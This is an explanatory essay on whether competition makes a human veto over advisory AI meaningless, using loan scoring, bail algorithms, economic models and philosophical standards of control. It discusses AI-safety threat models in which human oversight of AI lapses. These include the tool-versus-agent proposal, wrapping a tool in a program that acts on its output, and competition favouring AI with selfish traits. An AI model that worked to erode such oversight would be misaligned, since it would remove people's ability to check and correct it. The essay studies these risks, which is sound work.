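# Competitive pressure to follow AI advice when a human keeps the final decision

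## Advice, autonomy and who decides

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. Banks use them to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to flag possible diagnoses. The person keeps the right to reject the advice, but that right can lose its value if people who use it do worse than rivals who simply follow the advice. How often this happens matters for a long-standing proposal for keeping people in control of AI, which is to let it advise but never act.

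### One loan decision

A woman applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's scoring system compares her record with those of past borrowers, puts her risk of default above the bank's limit and recommends refusal. A loan officer has talked to her, knows she has just started a steady job, and is allowed to approve the loan anyway. A nearby bank buys the same score and refuses everyone above the limit.

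The scoring system is advisory AI, meaning it recommends or scores but cannot carry out the decision. An officer who approves the loan makes an override, which is a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. The veto is the right to override, and the override rate is the share of recommendations from which officers depart. Discretion is narrower than the veto because it is the freedom to depart from a recommendation without penalty. An officer whose bonus shrinks with every override has a veto but very little discretion.

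The officer learned soft information in conversation, meaning knowledge that is hard to record as data. Such knowledge is a large part of why the bank has an officer. An officer who refuses the loan merely because of the score is deferring to it, while one who studies the file and independently decides to refuse is not. The bank's records look identical in both cases, so they don't show whether the officer deferred.

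Suppose the first bank's officers approve 100 applicants a year against the score, that 12 of them default, and that such loans break even at 5 defaults. The first bank loses money on these loans, while the second bank, which turned such applicants down, does not. The first bank can raise its rates to cover the loss, but its good borrowers can then move to the second. This is competitive pressure, meaning a loss of income, position or survival that falls on those who do worse than their rivals. If only 2 of the 100 default, the pressure falls on the second bank instead, because the first bank's officers used soft information to find good customers whom the second turned down. Competition therefore penalizes overrides only when they are worse on average than the advice.

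### Tools and agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (Karnofsky, 2012) distinguishes AI that advises from AI that acts. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research group that worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Karnofsky thought the group had overlooked a safer design, the "tool". Both a tool and an "agent" start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data. The tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and the main alternatives, while the agent executes it.

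Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that a program like this has no overall aim in the world, so there is no reason to expect it to trick the driver. Most software already separates calculating from acting, so programmers could leave out the acting. He wrote that an AGI built this way would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one that acts.

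Karnofsky had put the idea to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, a year earlier. In the edited record of their call and emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the design is essentially two lines of code, one that computes a prediction for a hypothetical action and one that prints it. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, and that no reasonable person would be tempted to do so. Tallinn thought the arrangement was unstable because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that queries the system for the best action and then carries it out.

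Tallinn had software in mind, but a person can also put a system's output directly into effect. A driver who takes every turn the navigation system suggests does this much as a few lines of code would, and so does a loan officer who signs every refusal a system recommends.

The 2012 post also discusses rivalry, under the heading of a race for power. Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to get ahead of other teams. Karnofsky replied that such a developer would be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and that the remedy was security against reckless launches. Both the objection and the reply concern people who abandon the tool design. Neither covers the case in which everyone keeps to that design and competition still determines what people do with the advice.

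Autonomy, a system's power to act on its own output without a person approving each action, comes in degrees. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum between people and machines. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on how people use machine advice, separates systems that only advise from systems that act, and places between them systems that act unless a human overseer overrides them. This middle arrangement is easy to confuse with advice because the overseer can still overrule the system. At the bank, such a system would send the refusal letter at midnight unless the officer stepped in, so an officer who did nothing would be refusing the loan.

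### Formal and real authority

The officer has the right to decide, but the officer's judgement may not shape the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the standard terms for this difference. Formal authority is the recognised right to make the decision, and real authority is actual influence over the decision, whoever holds that right.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate, who can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects look alike at the start and at least one would be very costly, so a superior who knows nothing will not pick one blind. With probability *E* the superior learns what every project would yield, and with probability *e* the subordinate does. An informed superior picks the best project, worth *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes a personal favourite, which is worth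 α*B* to the superior on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the two want the same thing. With *g*(*E*) as the cost of finding out, the superior can expect

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − *g*(*E*).

In the middle term, real authority passes to the subordinate. An uninformed superior can approve the subordinate's proposal and get α*B* on average, reject it and get nothing, or choose something else at random and probably lose. Approving is therefore the sensible choice, which Aghion and Tirole call rubber-stamping. In their model, the superior could always overrule the subordinate but would expect to do worse.

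In an invented example, the superior is informed 20% of the time, the subordinate is informed 90% of the time, and α is 0.8. The superior then makes a real choice in 20% of cases, the subordinate's proposal goes through in 72%, and nothing happens in the other 8%. The superior's average return, before subtracting the cost of becoming informed, is about 0.78*B*. A superior who vetoed everything they had not personally verified would get 0.2*B*.

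The model also describes how hard the superior will try to become informed. A small increase in the chance of being informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* per unit, which is 0.28*B* with the numbers above. With a better subordinate, for whom *e* is 0.99 and α is 0.95, this falls to about 0.06*B*, so the superior has less reason to check the advice. Overload and urgency also reduce checking, since a superior with too many files or too few hours learns less about each file.

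Most of this also applies when the superior is a loan officer and the subordinate is a scoring system. The system draws on far more repayment histories than any officer will ever see, and it can gain authority without anyone granting it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that people may start deferring to a system that keeps showing competence, and that an informal hierarchy can form as a result.

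A human subordinate who expects to be overruled stops looking for good projects, which is one of the main reasons Aghion and Tirole give for handing over formal authority. A scoring system works the same way however often officers overrule it, so keeping a human veto does less harm in this respect than it would with human staff.

The other change concerns α. Subordinates favour projects that suit their careers or their comfort. A score has no such interests, so the gap between what it recommends and what the bank wants comes from whoever chose its target and its limits. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studied this for commercial language models. Park argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers keep the final decision. The vendor decides in advance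 how far the recommendations can move. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after it was trained on the vendor's chosen values, and the later version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Some of the authority managers lose may therefore pass to the vendor.

An uninformed superior can still demand proof. Aghion and Tirole note in passing that if one project would lose money, and the subordinate can prove which one, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate does so. This works only if the superior can check the evidence, and a number alone provides no evidence to check.

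In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide where authority lay in a case very like the loan above. A lender had turned down a woman after SCHUFA, a German credit information company, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. It outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors and their weights. The German court that referred the case pointed out that the lender could not explain them either, because it did not have them.

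SCHUFA appealed to formal authority, and the CJEU did not accept the argument. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that a score is itself such a decision insofar as clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) traces this to the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling settles who counts as the decider, but not why lenders followed the score so closely. Aghion and Tirole's model, which contains no rival firm, shows that competition need not be the reason.

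### Adopting, following and letting act

A bank adopts an advisory system when it buys the score and puts it on the officer's screen. The officer follows the advice by refusing the applicants the system recommends refusing. The bank lets the system act when it removes the officer and the website issues the refusals. People often confuse these steps and use evidence about one to prove another. Figures on how many firms have bought AI don't show how often officers override it. A low override rate may mean that officers defer to the system, or that they assessed the applicants themselves and agreed. It is also little evidence of whether the bank is about to remove its officers, because the bank might keep them for the cases in which they disagree.

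*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, found several of these arrangements. Clinicians who used diagnostic aids still made the final decision and remained accountable for it. Other workers had to explain to customers decisions that the system had in effect made. A third group kept their professional judgement, but their employers expected them to start from the system's recommendation. All of these workplaces had adopted AI, but they left their staff with very different amounts of real authority.

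### Rivalry and other reasons to follow

People follow advice for reasons that have nothing to do with competitors, most obviously because they are ordered to. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that employees may have to follow a system they distrust, and that others may trust its advice without accepting its right to direct them. One worker in *From Tool to Agent* compared the system to "a new manager" and described a weekly visit from someone who checked that staff were following it.

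Pressure can also come from the state, even when a bank has no nearby competitors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. In its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC told the chief executives of those banks that its examiners had seen scoring models used inconsistently, "including excessive overrides". In its news release, the OCC (1997) warned that such overrides can undermine the integrity of the model.

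People also follow AI advice out of habit. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it can occur without pressure from a boss or regulator.

A rough way to tell these causes apart is to imagine that the rival bank did not exist. The competitive pressure would disappear, but the order, the supervisor's bulletin and the habit would remain. In practice the causes overlap. A manager may order officers to follow the score because a rival bank does, so the officers are responding to an order and the bank to competition. Even so, the remedies differ, because a manager can withdraw an order, a regulator can rewrite its guidance, and training may weaken a habit, but one firm acting alone cannot remove competitive pressure.

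The source of the pressure matters to the proposal that AI should only advise. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that argues rivals will abandon such a rule, describes its strict form, in which humans approve and execute every action. The rule provides safety because a person can stop a bad plan after the system displays it and before anyone carries it out. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) warns that this kind of approval can become ceremonial, and that people may then be blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. If competition makes approval ceremonial, people could fully comply with a ban on autonomous action and still approve the system's recommendations unchanged.

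### Four test cases

Correspondence chess players have days for each move, and all of them can consult an engine. Speed gives nobody an edge and every game has a public result, so the game shows what a human veto is worth under those conditions. In quantitative trading, statistical models select investments, and the effect of departing from a model can be measured in money. Some trading firms forbid overriding the model. Credit scoring shows whether soft information can make overrides profitable when lenders compete and supervisors monitor how often they override. Clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or treatments to doctors and nurses, is a useful contrast because liability and staff targets put pressure on clinicians even where competition between hospitals is weak.

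## When a right to refuse advice is real

Competition would make a right to refuse AI advice meaningless if it removed something the right requires. Four conditions seem necessary: the person can form a separate judgement of the case, has time to do so, can refuse without intolerable consequences, and would refuse in some cases that we can describe beforehand.

### The four conditions

A person's judgement is separate if they could reach it without the recommendation. A loan officer should usually look at the credit score, but needs some other basis for deciding whether it is wrong, such as an interview, a pay slip or knowledge of where the score tends to fail. The lender in the SCHUFA case had no way to check the score.

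Time limits how many cases a person can judge properly. Suppose an officer receives 80 files in an eight-hour day and needs 20 minutes to assess each one properly. The officer can assess 24 of them and has to accept the score on the other 56. Choosing the right 24 helps a great deal, but the officer can still exercise an informed veto on less than a third of the files.

The burden of refusing can fall on the officer, as a lost bonus, or on the bank, as lost business. A bank may promise its officers complete freedom and then find that it can't afford the way they use it. "Bearable" is a vague term. Every override carries some burden, if only paperwork, and a veto can be real even if using it is unpleasant. The burden is too heavy when people who are fairly sure the advice is wrong follow it anyway.

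Some people have the knowledge, time and freedom to refuse advice but have decided always to follow it. A real veto therefore also requires that one can say in advance what would make the person refuse. A loan officer, for instance, might refuse to follow a credit score that counts a stranger's debts because the stranger and the applicant share a name. A bank can test this by adding a few such files to the officer's usual cases.

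Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a similar list of what a person needs to reduce the risks of an AI system: causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (the ability to choose any available action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Causal power rules out "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. Self-control includes attention, so a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander does not meet that condition.

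That list doesn't separately include what a person would lose by refusing advice. An officer who would lose their job after one override still has a working override button, good information and good intentions, and whether they have self-control is open to interpretation. Competitive pressure works through such losses, so a test for it needs to treat them separately.

An overseer's intentions are the hardest part of oversight to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

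The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't show that the participants knew less, but they suggest that someone with no real option may stop feeling responsible for finding out. *Don't blame me* adds that knowledge and causal influence may matter less when an organisation uses oversight mainly to improve performance. A bank that wants only accurate decisions may therefore care little whether its officers' veto is real.

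### Three hard examples

A reviewer who writes down her own answer to every file before looking at the system's may find that the two always match. She still meets all four conditions, because she would have refused if her answer had differed. Her override rate is zero, the same as that of a colleague who signs without reading, but the bank could tell the two reviewers apart by keeping her written answers or by planting errors.

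If the system makes mistakes and she always agrees with it, she makes the same mistakes. Her veto is real, but it has no value on these files. It becomes valuable only if the system fails in a new way that she would notice.

A veto can also be real even if nobody uses it for years. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes the collision avoidance systems on modern aircraft. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default, but policies allow them to overrule it in some cases, such as when the pilot of the other plane is obviously overriding theirs. A pilot may never meet that situation in a whole career. Pilots don't have time to judge every near miss afresh, but they may have time to recognise one exception they learned in training. Their veto is real for that exception, though they have almost no real power to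 refuse in other cases. Even this limited veto is hard to maintain if the skill it depends on fades with disuse.

Finally, suppose a clerk rejects one recommendation in twenty by rolling a twenty-sided die. He has time, nobody punishes him, and his record shows regular disagreement. Anyone can foresee roughly how many recommendations he will refuse, but not which ones, because nothing in a file affects his answer. The condition that refusals be foreseeable must therefore mean that they depend on the case. The clerk then fails the condition, and the two people who never override anything meet it.

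### Why the override rate misleads

When advice is usually right, a reviewer who overrides it at random introduces more errors than they fix. Suppose a system gives advice on 1,000 decisions, each with two possible answers, and is right on 900. Reviewer A overrides 50 recommendations, correcting 40 errors and making 10 right answers wrong. Reviewer B overrides 50 at random. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, B will, on average, correct 5 errors and make 45 right answers wrong.

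| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 930 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 860 |

A and B both override 5% of the advice, but A ends with 70 more right answers. With only two possible answers, an override is right exactly when the advice is wrong. If a share *h* of *n* overrides is correct, the number of right answers changes by *n*(2*h* − 1), so overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct. A is correct in 80% of overrides and B in 10%, so a reviewer who never overrides gets many more right answers than B.

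*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a large American city, where 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted who would miss a court date or face a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

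Measuring whether these overrides helped was hard because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges to defendants more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone, so the researchers could extrapolate from the pattern across judges to estimate how often defendants would misbehave if all of them were released. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

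An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 69% did worse than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, but the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. How often judges overrode the algorithm had no statistically significant relationship with how well they did. The better and worse judges also overrode it for similar-looking defendants, and seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race.

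The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the study shows how many judges beat the algorithm more reliably than it shows which ones did. Even so, it is strong evidence that a high override rate is not a reliable sign of useful oversight. These judges had a real veto and used it freely, though they usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. A firm with staff like these would gain on average by forbidding overrides, but it would lose the contribution of its best tenth.

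Angelova and colleagues also separate two reasons for overriding. A judge may disagree with the algorithm about who is dangerous, or may accept its ranking but want to release more people. In the second case, the misconduct rate among defendants the judge releases matches the algorithm's at the same release rate. Similarly, a loan officer may accept a risk ranking but approve applicants just above the limit because the bank can take a little more risk. An override rate combines these policy differences with disagreements about the facts.

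### What a penalty on dissent does

A reviewer who can tell good overrides from bad ones may still keep quiet if mistakes made against the advice cost more than mistakes made with it. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, as the reviewer sees it, *b* the gain from a right outcome, and *c* an extra penalty for an override that turns out to be a mistake. Following the advice brings (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Overriding it brings *qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*. Overriding is the better choice when

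*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c* > (1 − *q*)*b*,

which rearranges to

*q* > (*b* + *c*) / (2*b* + *c*).

With no penalty, the threshold is 1/2, so the reviewer overrides whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right. When *c* is twice *b*, the threshold rises to 3/4. A reviewer who thinks the advice has a 70% chance of being wrong will then follow it, although an employer who cared only about correct outcomes would want the reviewer to override it.

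Suppose that the advice had a 95% chance of being wrong in 20 of Reviewer A's 50 overrides, and a 70% chance in the other 30. On average, the first 20 correct 19 errors and replace 1 right answer with a wrong one, while the other 30 correct 21 errors and replace 9 right answers, which gives the totals in the table. If the employer sets *c* at 2*b*, A still makes the first 20 overrides but not the other 30. A's score drops from 930 to 918, and the override rate from 5% to 2%. To a manager who watches only the override rate, A appears to have become more willing to trust the system. A penalty of at least 18*b* would be needed to suppress the remaining 20 overrides.

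By contrast, a penalty *k* for every override, right or wrong, whether in paperwork or lost bonus, raises the threshold to 1/2 + *k*/(2*b*). Once *k* reaches *b*, the threshold is 1 and the reviewer never overrides, even when certain that the advice is wrong. A form that takes an hour to fill in could therefore end the veto in practice, even if nobody in the firm decided to abolish it.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) includes the penalty for mistaken overrides in a model of a decision-maker, such as a judge choosing between jail and release. The algorithm has learned from many past cases and the judge has heard the defendant answer questions, so each has information the other lacks. The judge suffers an extra loss for releasing someone against a recommendation to jail if that person goes on to offend. If both kinds of error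 otherwise carry a loss of *b* and the extra loss is *c*, the model gives the threshold above. The judge follows the recommendation too often and makes less use of what they learned in the courtroom.

The penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model may come from audits or public backlash, but it can also be psychological. People tend to feel losses more sharply than equal gains, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure a loss. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should less often recommend the option that carries a penalty when the judge rejects it, or give no recommendation when it is unsure. Giving no recommendation loses some information, but it lets the judge decide a borderline case without the extra penalty.

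There is field evidence that recommendations change the consequences of a mistake for the person deciding. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this as judges being less liable for a mistake when a recommendation supported it. Protecting judges who follow the advice from blame has the same effect on their choice as punishing those who don't. *c* therefore depends on the difference in blame between being wrong with the advice and being wrong against it.

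Competition can create such a difference even in a firm that never disciplines anyone. If every rival follows the same advice and it turns out to be wrong, a firm that also followed it stays level with them. A firm that rejects the advice falls behind if its own decision is wrong and gets ahead if it is right. But when falling behind could close the firm and getting ahead would only add to its profit, the firm has reason to want much better than even odds of being right before it rejects the advice.

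### Two philosophical standards

Diplomats and scholars developed the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, where many wanted people to stay in charge but few could say what that involved. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for such control, because the person might only press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, adapted from philosophical work on moral responsibility.

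The "tracking" condition requires the whole decision-making system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition. It gave good results, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold that person responsible for its effects.

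A system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its operator, so it could be under meaningful human control without an operator approving each decision. Such a system could still serve bad ends.

In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives an order, the slave can act only with the master's permission.

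The two standards can give different results for the reviewer who always reaches the system's answer independently. Suppose her manager could dismiss her on a whim but would in fact accept her objections. She has meaningful control because her decisions respond to the right reasons and she understands the system. By Pettit's standard, however, she is not free to refuse, because her veto depends on her manager's goodwill. Clear rules against punishing honest overrides would make her free to refuse by that standard, even if all her decisions stayed the same.

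An unused veto can also meet Pettit's standard without giving people meaningful human control. Suppose officers have a fully secure right to overrule a score. The vendor's modellers know where the score fails but assume the officers will catch the failures. The officers know they will have to answer for the decisions but think the score is better than it is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap of this kind between programmers and military commanders. They consider such a system outside meaningful human control because nobody both understands its limits and knows they will have to answer for the decisions. The officers' position still meets Pettit's standard because nobody can stop them from refusing.

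The random clerk fails the tracking condition because his refusals depend on a die, but he may still satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who knowingly decides an important matter by tossing a coin must accept being held accountable for the result, so the clerk can be to blame without being in control. For Pettit, the clerk is free, since nobody can interfere with his choices, but the applicants are not free unless they can appeal, because he can turn them down for no reason.

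Neither standard applies easily to competitive pressure. A bank may have to follow the score or lose its customers, even if no single rival has power over it. The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that if the mere potential to interfere counts as domination, Pettit's view would condemn all market competition. Pettit rejects that conclusion and has cited with approval Adam Smith's belief that markets can make people less dependent on one another.

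It is less clear whether the bank is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list coercive threats among the things that stop a person from acting on good reasons, and an officer who sees that an applicant deserves a loan but denies it to keep the bank in business is somewhat like a person under threat. But the owners' wish to keep the bank open is also a human reason, and a system that follows the score responds to it very well. If the owners' reasons are the ones that count, the bank is under meaningful human control, even though the officer can't refuse the advice without risking the bank's survival.

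## The argument that rivalry makes optional advice compulsory

The argument that competition makes a veto useless in practice has five premises:

1. The advice beats unaided human judgement on whatever the rivals compete over.
2. The rivals can get the advice.
3. Doing worse than rivals brings real losses.
4. People cannot recover the difference by picking which advice to refuse.
5. No law, customer preference or agreement among rivals offsets the loss.

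If all five hold, the competitors that remain will be those that follow the advice. Some firms start following it, and others keep refusing until they close.

Competition does not force the bank to follow the score if any one of the premises is false. If its officers judge applicants better than the score does, the bank will make money when they reject the score's advice. If no rival can buy the score, no rival can gain an advantage by following it. A bank with no competitors nearby can make poor loans for years, and a law requiring every lender to interview applicants would burden them all equally.

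The argument needs premise 4 because premise 1 only compares the score with an officer who never sees it, whereas the bank is choosing between an officer who always follows the score and one who sometimes refuses. Reviewer A, for example, did better than the advice alone by refusing some of it. A firm with reviewers like that would gain an advantage over its competitors by letting them refuse advice.

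### Two published versions

Hendrycks (2023) makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, as part of a larger argument that competition will favour AI systems with selfish traits. In a story that Hendrycks labels speculative, people check the output of AI systems carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies drop the checks to save money. A company whose system has produced good advertisements from detailed instructions finds it more efficient to ask only for a new campaign. Companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

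Hendrycks argues mostly for premise 1. Computer processors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine could have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. It could also read everything written on a subject and copy itself without limit.

Varied groups often decide better than a single expert, which might be a reason to keep people involved. In defense of premise 4, Hendrycks expects that reason to lapse once AI is better in nearly every respect, just as adding toddlers would not improve a jury of adults. But toddlers on a jury would hear the same evidence as the adults, whereas a loan officer who has met the applicant may have information the scoring system lacks. That information can improve the decision even if the system reasons far better than the officer.

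In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. They predict that AI will make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, and that companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. These predictions rely on premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 follows because firms can copy software quickly and cheaply, while an expert takes years to train. For premise 4, they argue that AI will work too fast and on too large and complex a scale for people to oversee it.

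They also describe how premise 4 could become true over time. Once firms and workers expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to invest in the human skill it requires. A bank that expects to end up following the score may stop training officers to recognize when it is wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues give premise 5 much more attention than Hendrycks, who mainly concedes that unprecedented coordination could stop the competition. In their account, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Existing rules may already favour machines, because companies that employ people must pay minimum wages and payroll contributions and meet safety standards. Customers who would rather deal with humans lose influence if their share of income falls.

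Both works are about AI with broad authority to act, and part of their case rests on the delay that human oversight causes. That part doesn't apply when AI only advises, because an officer can sign a recommendation in seconds. A side that refuses the advice therefore loses out only if it makes worse decisions without it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The five premises don't need that assumption, since all of them could be true of a simple scoring model from the 1990s or false of the best system now on sale.

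### Two payoff tables

Suppose two banks each choose whether to follow a score. If both ignore it, each earns 5. If only one follows it, that bank earns 7, partly by taking the other's best borrowers, and the other earns 2. If both follow it, each earns 4. In each cell below, Bank A's profit comes first.

| | Bank B ignores the score | Bank B follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A ignores the score | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
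| Bank A follows the score | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B ignores the score, A earns 7 by following it and 5 by ignoring it. If B follows the score, A earns 4 by following it and 2 by ignoring it. Whatever B does, A earns more by following the score, and the same is true of B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both banks follow the score and earn 4, although each would have earned 5 if both had ignored it.

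Now suppose that each bank earns 6 when both follow, and nothing else changes.

| | Bank B ignores the score | Bank B follows the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A ignores the score | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Bank A follows the score | 7, 2 | 6, 6 |

Following is still the better choice whatever the other bank does, because 7 is more than 5 and 6 is more than 2. But both banks now finish better off than they started, so rivalry has spread an improvement. A manager can't tell just from feeling forced to follow the score whether rivalry has left the industry better or worse off. The pressure is greater in this second case, where both banks gain, because a bank that refuses alone gives up 4 instead of 2.

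When both banks use the score, neither can use it to take the other's borrowers. Each bank saves money on defaults, but it pays for the score and loses the profit from reliable borrowers it wrongly turns away. The first table applies if the savings are smaller than those two costs combined, and the second applies if they are larger.

Advice is likely to trap rivals who compete for a fixed prize, such as first place in a ranking, because better advice can't create more first places. It can also trap them if it doesn't account for something that none of them can protect alone without falling behind. Advice that prevents waste is more likely to leave everyone better off.

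These numbers measure only the banks' profits. Both banks might fall to 4 because they passed their savings on to borrowers as lower interest rates, in which case the public could gain even though the banks are worse off. The banks could also earn 6 each while refusing loans to people who would have repaid them.

The tables also show how large an offset would have to be to make premise 5 false. In the first table, a bank could ignore the score without losing out if customers paid it a premium worth more than 2 for a human decision. A fine of more than 2 for following the score would have the same effect. A private agreement between the banks to ignore the score would be weaker because either bank could earn 7 instead of 5 by secretly breaking it, though banks that expect to compete for years have some reason to keep their word. In the second table, the banks would have no reason to make such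 an agreement.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, consider how ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could push institutions to rely on AI without anyone intending harm. Their examples of possible responses include limits on automation in high-stakes industries, audits, protection for whistleblowers and rules that require a human in the loop. A human-in-the-loop rule binds every rival, so no bank falls behind by employing the human. But the rule only guarantees that somebody signs off. If the bank still loses money each time that person rejects the score, the rule does not change the choice between following and ignoring it.

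### How quickly markets punish worse decisions

Losses can be real, as premise 3 requires, and still take decades to matter. Suppose two firms start at the same size and reinvest their profits. One follows better advice and grows at 8% a year, while the other grows at 6%. After 30 years, the first firm is (1.08/1.06)³⁰, or about 1.75, times as large as the second. The second has still grown nearly sixfold and makes up 36% of their combined size, though its managers could have been overriding good advice for their whole careers.

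If two firms start at the same size and one grows 20% a year while the other grows 6%, the faster firm is about 3.5 times as large after ten years, and the slower firm makes up 22% of their combined size. An advantage this large could change an industry within one manager's career.

A firm can get into trouble much sooner if its rivals cut their prices. Suppose the advice saves rivals 2% of revenue, they cut their prices by the same amount, and a firm that refuses the advice has to match them. If that firm used to keep 10% of its revenue as profit, it now keeps about 8%. If it kept only 1%, it now loses money and will eventually have to follow the advice or close.

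The economist Armen Alchian similarly argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that to survive, a firm needs positive profits, not the largest possible ones, and has to be better only than its actual competitors. If every bank in a town chooses its borrowers badly, they can all stay open. A firm's losses therefore depend on whether its rivals can get the advice and on what they do with it.

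Alchian also warned against taking survival as proof of good judgement. In one example, thousands of travellers choose roads out of Chicago at random, and only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on that road get furthest and look wise. In another, which Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the scores are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So if all the surviving banks follow a score, that alone doesn't prove the score is good.

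Competition also can't reward a method that no firm tries. If every bank forbids overrides, none will learn that some officers could outperform the score, as about a tenth of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study outperformed their algorithm.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys later economists' attempts to establish when markets favour better decisions. In a simple model with fixed prices and the same technology for everyone, the firms that maximise profit have the most to reinvest, and they come to dominate. When prices can move, however, each firm's profits depend on how much capital its rivals have. The most profitable method can then keep changing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. A long enough run of unlucky losses will also bankrupt a firm whose owners maximise the expected value of their dividends, because they leave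 only limited reserves in it.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, find a stronger result for investors in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. Other things being equal, including investors' patience, those with accurate beliefs end up with the wealth. Investors who are certain that something won't happen sell every claim that pays out if it does, so they have nothing when it happens, while those with accurate beliefs hold claims on what occurs.

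The result can fail when markets are incomplete. If over-optimistic investors push up the price of an asset, rational investors may respond by saving less, and their share of wealth can shrink to nothing. Lending markets are far from complete. A bank can't buy a claim on whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that lenders with better judgement will displace the others.

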